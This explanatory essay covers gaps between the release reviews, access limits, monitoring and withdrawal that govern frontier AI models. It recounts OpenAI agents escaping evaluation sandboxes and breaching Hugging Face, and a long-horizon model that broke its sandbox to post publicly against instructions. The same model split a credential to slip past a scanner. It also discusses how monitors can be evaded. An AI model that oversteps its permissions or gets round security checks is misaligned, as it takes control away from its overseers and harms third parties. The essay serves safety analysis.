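# Gaps between release reviews, access restrictions, monitoring and withdrawal of AI models

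## The stages of a model's life and the controls on each

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a developer computes in training. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model. The file exists for months before the public can use the model, and it usually remains after public access ends. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable models of their day), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, apply different controls at different times. One team tests the model before release, another vets customers, a third monitors how people use it, and someone has the authority to shut it off. Each control covers only part of the model's life, and some risks fall outside all of them.

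### The stages

In the first stage, training, the developer's computers adjust the model's weights over weeks or months, and staff save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, the model attempts tasks and a program adjusts the weights according to the model's score. Many of those tasks involve running code, so a model can act on computers well before it goes on sale. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, warns that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training.

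Testing overlaps with training. The developer's staff measure what a checkpoint can do and try to defeat its safeguards, the measures that limit what a model does or what users can get from it. External evaluators (companies, institutes or government bodies) sometimes do the same.

Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it. The model can then access far more than it could in a test. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's practices, mentions access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

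In restricted access, the developer releases the model to selected outsiders, often with fewer safeguards than the public version has. General release opens the model to anyone who signs up or, for an open-weight model, to anyone who downloads the weights. The developer then updates the model, its safeguards or the tools around it, often under the same product name. Withdrawal removes access, perhaps only temporarily. Retirement ends the service permanently, usually because a successor has replaced the model. The weights still exist after withdrawal or retirement unless someone deletes them.

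In practice these stages overlap, since employees keep using a model while customers use it, and training of the next version starts from the current one. Others also divide the sequence differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divided release alone into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open.

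### The four controls

In a release review, a developer tests its own model and decides whether it may offer the model to outsiders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Reviewers first ask whether the model has crossed a capability threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If it has, they ask whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says the forum's members typically follow the same order, assessing capabilities first and then mitigations.

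How early a developer must have safeguards in place depends on the level of risk the review finds. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" threshold, and during development for a model at the "Critical" threshold. A High rating in cybersecurity also calls for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. The framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It leaves lesser harms to the company's other safety work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve company policies and for halting development in eight.

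OpenAI's version of this control is changing. In July 2026 its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A month later OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would put a review months before release.

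Access restrictions let the developer decide who may use the model and for what, starting when the first outsider gets access. Before then, ordinary staff permissions serve a similar purpose. At general release, most of the restrictions are lifted, but account checks remain. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) divides the controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who can do what with the model. For example, a developer worried about medical diagnosis can turn away customers who want the model for that purpose, without removing medicine from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to get around the use controls, and they work best while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Even then, the developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their credentials or screens, as Solaiman pointed out.

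Monitoring tracks how a model behaves, using automated tools that scan the requests it receives and the answers it gives. Some of these tools are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers likely to cause harm. The developer runs the monitoring and decides when it starts. The natural time to start was when the first outside customer got access, but OpenAI, at least, now starts earlier. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with internal use of its coding tool Codex. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models check its reasoning and tool use, other agents can read the whole transcript, and human responders take over when an alert may call for intervention.

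Deployment corrections are limits that a developer places on a model after release. They range from blocking one function to withdrawal, which shuts off all access. The developer usually decides, but a government can compel it to act. Anthropic suspended its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026 to comply with US export controls (Xataka, 2026). Unlike the other controls, withdrawal involves no examination. It relies on findings from monitoring or outside reports, so it can be no quicker than they are. It also depends on the weights not being public. OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft had disrupted state-linked hackers who were abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without going through OpenAI.

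### How the controls came to centre on release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. It began using the name "staged release" only in May, MIT Technology Review noted, for a plan to publish successively larger versions and study the effects of each. It released a medium-sized model that month, one with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November. Selected research partners tested the larger versions before the public could use them. At Cornell University, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version before it, and the small difference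 made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on their own texts) to produce propaganda for four ideologies. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Staging the release also gained less time than it seemed to, since by August OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

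When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights and offered access only through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. OpenAI (2020) cited as reasons revenue, the cost of running such a large model, and the ability to respond to misuse after release. Access began as a private beta, every application had to pass a review before going live, and OpenAI could cut off any customer. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that by March 2022 the company had dropped the waiting list and stopped hundreds of actors, some for misuse it had not expected, such as spam for dubious medical products. Solaiman found that other large companies also kept their most powerful language models closed or limited in these years. After ChatGPT launched, companies generally opened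 new models to everyone at once. That changed in 2026, and Xataka likens the new pattern to phased drug trials or to arms sales with a list of authorised buyers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went first to selected cybersecurity workers. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has additional safeguards in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its developer conference, after the model failed tests of whether it stayed within the tasks users gave it.

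The early focus on public release was reasonable. Carmakers crash-test cars before selling them, toymakers check for choking hazards and drug companies run clinical trials, because the person most at risk is the one who uses the product. METR draws this comparison and grants that testing before deployment suits AI too if most of the danger comes from malicious users or mass adoption, but it objects that theft, misuse by staff and the model's own actions can all do harm before deployment. The fears about GPT-2 were entirely about what outsiders would do with it. Models were also weak enough that companies had little reason to guard their own staff's use of them. As late as April 2025, OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. The focus on release also affected how OpenAI built GPT-3. The company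 later admitted that it had first viewed the model as an internal research artifact and had filtered toxic training data less aggressively than it might have for a product.

### Coverage gaps

A coverage gap is a period, model version, group of users or organisation to which a risk applies but no effective control does. Both conditions count. An unreviewed model that can do no harm leaves no gap, and a control that exists on paper but fails in practice does not close one. Gaps fall roughly into four kinds:

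- Timing: the control starts too late or ends too early. A review on the eve of release comes after months of internal use.
- Version: the control examined another version or configuration. Tests of Fable 5.1 with its added safeguards would not settle how the same model behaves as Mythos 5.1.
- Assignment: no organisation has the job. Solaiman cites a survey in which only about half of language-technology researchers held that developers bear ethical responsibility for what others do with a system after its public release.
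- Communication: a finding does not reach whoever could act on it. When OpenAI tried to discuss GPT-2 with groups that had built similar models, it was often unclear whom to contact in an organisation about unreleased work.

This sorting is an aid to reading incidents and not an established taxonomy. Many incidents fit two of the kinds at once.

An invented example shows how gaps arise at a developer that has all four controls but monitors only outside traffic. Its employees start using a new model on 15 March, and partner companies start on 1 May. The developer carries out its release review on 20 June and releases the model to the public on 1 July. It ships an update without a new review on 1 September. On 1 November it withdraws the model from the public but keeps the weights.

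| Stage | Release review | Access restriction | Monitoring | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing, before 15 March | None | Research staff only | None | Developer can stop the run |
| Internal use, from 15 March | None for 97 days | Employees only | None | Possible, but no monitoring to prompt it |
| Partner access, from 1 May | None for 50 days | Employees and named partners | Partner traffic | Developer can cut off partners |
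| Review, 20 June | Examines the current version | Employees and named partners | Partner traffic | Developer can cut off partners |
| General release, from 1 July | Applies to this version | Account checks | All outside traffic | Developer can cut off anyone |
| Updated version, from 1 September | None for 61 days | Account checks | All outside traffic, with classifiers tuned to the old version | Developer can restore the old version |
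| After public withdrawal, from 1 November | None | Employees only | None | Complete for the public; staff can still run the model |

A reviewed version was in use on only 73 of the 231 days between 15 March and 1 November, even though the developer could truthfully say that it reviewed the model before releasing it. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Ninety-seven days of internal use are no cause for concern if the model can only summarise email, but they are a serious concern if it can find and exploit software flaws while connected to the company's code. Similarly, the September update matters more if it lets the model run programs on a customer's computer than if it corrects a formatting fault.

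Timing gaps and version gaps need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. If the developer moved its review to 14 March, it would close the 97-day timing gap but not the version gap in September. It would also review an earlier checkpoint, so if training continued between March and July, it would release a version it had not reviewed. Closing both gaps takes an early review and a rule about which later changes require a new one.

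The gap in the last row of the table is partly about timing and partly about who is responsible. The team that watches customers stops monitoring when outside traffic stops, but employees can still run the model and a thief can still copy the weights. Unless someone has given another team the job of guarding the model, nobody is doing it, even though the company thought the model dangerous enough to withdraw.

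A table of dates does not show communication gaps. On 20 May, for example, a partner might discover a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block, and report it to a sales contact. If the report never reaches the people preparing the June review, they will approve the model without knowing about the flaw.

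## Training and testing before the release review

Customers cannot access a model that is still in training, so the main danger at this stage is what the model itself does with the tools its tasks give it. Developers limit this danger by controlling the computers the model runs on. They run its programs in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet and the company's other systems, and restrict what those programs may read, change or install. They also monitor runs in progress for trouble and keep logs so that staff can later reconstruct what the model did.

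All of this gets in the way of research, so developers make exceptions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's setup until July 2026. Each run had its own container, but some tasks needed web pages or extra software, which OpenAI supplied through a web cache and an internal store of software packages. Many runs logged in to the same store with the same credentials, so the runs were separate from one another only as long as the store was secure.

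A release review cannot make up for weaknesses like this, partly because of its date and partly because some models never reach one. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, along with in-house agents that substantially advance the capability frontier. It examines a checkpoint during development only if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk by then. A research prototype that a handful of staff use can fall outside these rules. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU law, is similarly limited to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around human oversight.

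The review also depends on tests that are themselves risky. To measure the full extent of a model's capabilities, testers use a version that rarely refuses and switch off the classifiers that would block a customer. METR found that company policies typically schedule these tests during training as well as before deployment. Contractors and institutes also run some. Each additional test is another time that a capable model runs with little to restrain it except the sandbox.

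### The High and Critical rule

The Preparedness Framework ties most safeguards to release. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model High if it can automate attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It rates a model Critical if the model can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

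A High model must have safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model must also have them during development. While a High model is in development, it needs only appropriate security controls. In April 2025, OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. It committed to halting development of any such model until it had done so, and it expected to revise the framework before one appeared.

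The rule makes sense if the danger of a High model comes mainly from what users do with it, since a model in a sandbox has no users. But in the same document, OpenAI warned that a High model able to work alone for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. OpenAI required safeguards against this only for large-scale internal deployment, and a few researchers running tests would hardly count as that. A High model under test could therefore have strong hacking skills and no refusals, with security controls as the only protection the framework required.

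### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. A research prototype, comparable in scale to OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work in groups of agents, and never intended to release it. Sol played a smaller part and ran without its usual classifiers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that both models were operating under reduced safeguards.

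Some of the agents got out of their sandboxes and onto the internet, where they looked for material that would help them solve their test tasks. They inferred that Hugging Face might host it. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They got from a single worker to several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. METR, which investigated with the research group Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 took part in the attack.

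Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack while investigating what looked like a separate problem in its research systems. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents left behind and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the attack. Willison (2026) reconstructed this sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

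By then staff had been seeing signs of trouble for almost two months. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of them and failed to act on others. The technical report gives the dates:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents exchanging messages on an improvised board and reaching the internet against the rules | Training and testing went on |
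| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After the software store crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | They took the store offline, revoked credentials and restricted access; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
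| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | They asked whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity in the research systems | They stopped the evaluation and traced the attack |

Isolation failed first, because a weakness in one shared service exposed many sandboxes together. The attack was still not inevitable. Two weeks before the intrusion, a tool raised an alarm, and a person investigated it and traced it to the right evaluation. But OpenAI had no rule that such an alarm stops the run. The on-call staff had an innocent explanation for the alarm, since a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. That is a good reason not to leave the decision to individual judgement when an alarm is raised.

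The May observation fits the communication gap described earlier. One team had seen the message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know it existed or how much it mattered. They repaired the software store and let the evaluations resume.

OpenAI also did not monitor the agents themselves closely. It already had systems that checked its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it concentrated them on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs and did not apply them to every run that used tools. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the July activity as unsafe. If so, the company was using a suitable control on customers' traffic, where models also had their other safeguards, while agents without those safeguards ran unmonitored in the test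 environment.

According to the technical report, the agents that set up a new message board on 8 July came from a model that had been in training while the old board and the unauthorised internet access were still available. OpenAI had closed those openings by 8 July but had not retrained the model. This makes the problem harder to fix, because the model may already have learned that looking for such openings is useful.

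### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI shut down the research prototype in steps. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads on that family of models were closed. On 25 July, the company ended all training and use of the prototype and its derivatives. On 29 July, however, staff found and stopped one more checkpoint.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for its next commercial model, GPT-6 Astra, and added that Astra had played no part in exploiting Hugging Face. That statement is accurate, but it covers only Astra and only the Hugging Face incident. According to the technical report, a different model from the same family had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own software store on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left there.

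OpenAI announced broader changes on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI now required stronger sandboxes for any code a model writes, and network barriers that hold even if an attacker breaks one service. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and to every use of Astra with tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, a rule the on-call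 staff did not have on 27 June.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, making it the first model to receive that rating.

It is arguable whether OpenAI followed its own framework, which called for the company to halt development until it had specified safeguards of a Critical standard. OpenAI instead delayed parts of Astra's development. In mid-August, some Astra training continued under the new security requirements, while many other workloads waited until they could meet them. The August requirements can be read as the missing standard, in which case work that met them could continue. But OpenAI wrote the requirements, judged its own compliance and published them in blog posts, although it had expected to revise the framework before any model reached this point. No new version appears to have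 been public by early December, three months after Astra's designation, even though Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* had reported that the rewrite was under way in August.

On 20 September, with the new arrangements in place, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot. According to Business Today, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again, and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days.

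During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its training environment. It had cut most outside connections after July but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services. Logging and authentication are themselves safety controls, so some of the controls had provided a way out of the environment. OpenAI patched the flaws and says that none of the routes its agents found was trivial to exploit without the monitors noticing.

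Since 1 October, OpenAI's frontier models have trained on a stored copy of web content, without live internet access. OpenAI intends to continue this until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not describe those safeguards. OpenAI has not physically disconnected its data centres, so the barriers are still software, which a sufficiently able model can probe. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher cited in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, estimated that physical separation would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and doubted that the extra security would be worth it.

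In its account of 18 November, OpenAI placed a safety review between the stages of a model's life and described containment as the main protection during research. The company now accepts that sandboxes alone cannot hold highly capable models, IT之家 reports. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), so nobody has to decide whether that alarm is serious.

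### Safety cases for training

On 29 September, during the second pause, OpenAI called for safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning runs continue. It meant a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on those industries to criticise how AI developers have adopted it, and defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses a wider definition, under which developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training and fine-tuning it.

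Safety cases are harder to make for training because the developer must argue, before the run starts, about a model that does not exist yet and whose abilities will change during training. An aircraft maker, by contrast, can argue from a finished design. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

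The proposal, as described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, asks for evidence on alignment training, containment and monitoring. The developer should show that training does not reward cheating. OpenAI recommends cleaning the task data, penalising models that exploit the test environment, tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and setting a level at which the run must not proceed. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide the rest. To test containment, the developer should repeatedly attack its own sandboxes using checkpoints from the same training run. Monitoring should catch nearly all misconduct as it happens and pause the run before harm occurs, and the records should be kept in storage that nobody can alter.

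The argument depends on these three parts failing independently. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model escapes its sandbox in one run out of 100 and that the monitors miss one escape in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, an escape goes unnoticed in one run out of 1,000. But if the skill a model uses to escape also helps it evade the monitors, the figure rises towards one in 100. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

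OpenAI's own best evidence for its monitoring comes from running the recorded July activity through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had built the system with that incident in mind. The September event is a fairer test because the monitors had not been built around it, and they did well. However, it counts against the containment part of the argument, because a model got out after two months of hardening.

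A safety case also has to stay true after approval. If OpenAI had written one for its cyber evaluations in the spring of 2026, it would presumably have included the claim that agents could not reach the internet without permission. By 26 May that claim was false, and a team at the company had seen that it was. The safety case would have helped only if that team had known about the claim and had the power to suspend the approval that depended on it.

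OpenAI has since built part of what this requires. In November it introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut off any research job from the model it uses. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case and receives an identification number. The servers that run the model check that number before they produce output. Once a person or a monitoring system cancels the job, output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, no job gets output. Because the servers do the checking, stopping a job does not depend on the researcher's code shutting down properly.

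The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. Before that, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The process can take an hour, if the monitors detect the problem at all. An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took half a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems, but a faster model would leave less time to respond.

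#### Who checks the argument

So far the people who approve these safety cases work for OpenAI, and outsiders have examined only parts of the system, on terms the company set. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the observation of late May and the alarm of 27 June, so the public knows about the most instructive failures mainly from OpenAI's own account, which the company deserves credit for publishing. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has released no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of the alarms were false.

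The last of these figures matters because if most alarms turn out to be false, staff will be tempted to find a reason to let the run continue, as the on-call team did in June. If the company never reports the figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the 30-minute rule still works under commercial pressure.

#### The cost in time

The two announced pauses totaled 25 days between July and October, though they covered different work. Many individual projects waited longer. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters in August that staff could not proceed with a workload until it met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). A pause also delays research meant to make training safer, and OpenAI limited this effect by moving safety and alignment work to the secured environments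 first.

Monitoring also requires computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to produce output, with large differences between workloads. A company that trains continuously needs this computing power all the time. Much of the summer's delay, by contrast, came from rebuilding systems that had not been designed for such capable models, so safety cases should take less time once the secure environments exist. They will still take some time, which a developer that skips them will save.

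#### Whether evidence from a smaller run holds for a larger one

In August OpenAI held back its largest run and used smaller ones to gather evidence. This is cheaper and safer than learning from the large run itself, but it assumes that the larger model will behave like the smaller one. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework addressed this by calling for new tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, as the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* recounts. (Effective compute is the amount of computation, adjusted for improvements in method.) *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* defended the short interval by pointing out that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argued that something that changes a model's risks could plausibly appear over a threefold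 increase or less.

The 2025 version ties tests to planned deployments and significant changes, and sets no such interval in its rules on what to test. OpenAI had a reason to move away from compute as a yardstick, since advances in reasoning now produce new abilities with less extra training. But this also weakens the inference from small runs to large ones, because the runs can differ in more than size. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the prototype that led the attack was no larger than a model OpenAI was already selling. It differed in being trained for persistence and teamwork, so evidence from Sol, a model of the same scale, would not have settled how it would behave.

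Some evidence in a safety case carries over from a smaller model to a larger one better than other evidence. A sandbox that a small model escapes is unfit for a larger one, but a sandbox that contains the small model may still fail, because a more capable model may find a route that the smaller one missed. Good behaviour in tests is even weaker evidence, since a more capable model may be better at recognising a test. In its framework, OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound for a similar reason. In September it advised attacking the sandbox with checkpoints from the training run itself, which is more reliable because the evidence comes from the model in question. However, the developer has to stop and repeat the exercise as the model improves, and each checkpoint must be safe enough to test before anyone knows what it can do.

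## Internal use of unreleased models

AI companies use new models for their own coding and research before offering them to anyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper was written for Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Stix and colleagues expected a growing number of the most advanced systems to stay inside the company, possibly for as long as they are in use.

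In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work for its developer, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. This definition is more useful for finding coverage gaps because employees keep using a model after its release, and their version may have permissions that the release review didn't cover.

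### How internal use differs from public release

The internal version of a model may refuse less than the public one, because the developer has not yet added all the safeguards or because researchers need a model without them. Outsiders can hardly tell how common this is. In 2025, Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies ran internal systems with incomplete guardrails and little scrutiny, but they knew of no public evidence either way. OpenAI has since disclosed some of its safeguards for internal use. According to IT之家, the company relies on the model's alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring, and mainly watches for models that get around security restrictions or send sensitive data where it should not go.

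A customer typically gives a model access to a conversation or a project, whereas an employee can give it access to the company's code and computing clusters, including the code that trains its successor. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model with that access could distort safety research, plant vulnerabilities in software or poison the next model's training data. They also cite Anthropic's report that staff who used its Mythos Preview model became, on average, four times as productive, which explains why companies accept the risk.

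A third difference is that an internal model keeps changing. A released model usually has a name and a system card, the document in which its developer reports the tests. Researchers can replace an internal model with a later checkpoint at any time, so even recent test results may be for a version that is no longer in use.

Finally, an unreleased model has no outside users to report problems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the ways the company may learn of a safety incident: automated monitoring, employees, user feedback, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. When only employees can use a model, the company depends mainly on its own monitoring and on employees' willingness to report problems with a tool they find useful.

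### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) describes three kinds of harm that testing a model just before release cannot prevent.

The first risk is that someone steals the weights and runs the model without the developer's safeguards, however well the model did in tests. METR adds that training is harder to undo than use. A developer can end the risk from public access or internal use by stopping it, but once the weights exist, someone can steal them, even if nobody trains or runs the model again.

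The second is misuse by staff. Employees might use a model for their own ideological or practical ends, and a few people could decide in secret how to use an extremely powerful system. The third is a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend. It might sabotage research, copy its weights off the company's hardware, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. METR notes that this could begin during training.

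METR compares work on unreleased models to research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where governments require strong security long before deployment. The comparison fits the risk of theft better than the risks of internal use, because AI companies also have their models help run the company.

METR says tests before release are probably necessary because they can prevent outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or spreading knowledge of how to build weapons of mass destruction. But it considers them insufficient and says companies neglect the alternatives. At a minimum, it wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also asks them to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, secure their existing weights before building more powerful models, and protect whistleblowers better.

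The third risk METR described was largely a prediction at the time of publication. The Hugging Face intrusion later confirmed it, though the intrusion began in a test rather than in everyday internal use. OpenAI had to suspend internal access to another model for similar behaviour before the intrusion.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, posted on 20 July 2026, describes what happened when employees started to use the model.

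OpenAI began by giving limited, monitored access to the model, which soon behaved in ways that the company's existing deployment evaluations had not captured. When earlier models met a restriction, they typically stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

One example came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better training schedule. OpenAI's staff had told it to post results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox and then submitting its work to the public repository.

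In another task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to retrieve them from the evaluation servers. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program was running. It stated in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

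Many safeguards for AI assistants check one action at a time, and this case shows why that is inadequate for a model that works for hours or days. Splitting a string and joining two strings are each harmless, and only the whole sequence shows that the model was getting a forbidden credential past a security check.

OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes. It built new evaluations from the incidents and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. It trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, because forgetting them had contributed to the problem. It added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user. It also let users see more clearly what the model had done.

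OpenAI then replayed a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low in severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

The replay is limited evidence because the post doesn't say how many actions were caught or missed, a replayed model doesn't always repeat what it did before, and OpenAI graded the misses itself. In one miss, every command the model ran was hanging, so it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command happened to time out before doing any damage, which the model's permissions would have limited but not prevented.

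Another weakness is that when the monitor pauses a session, the user reviews the alert and may let the work continue if the alarm seems false. Users want their tasks finished, which gives them a reason to judge the alarm false. Still, letting them decide is sensible for a tool that interrupts people often, and OpenAI says the first version was deliberately cautious.

#### Learning from live use

OpenAI concludes that developers cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of tests, so they should start with limited use, monitor the model closely, and be ready to pause it or roll it back. They should then use what they learn to improve the tests before expanding access.

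Employees found these failures when the model could already do harm. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had seen it and adopted the method. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same contest. This leak improved a public competition, but closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if the model had published a credential or a working exploit.

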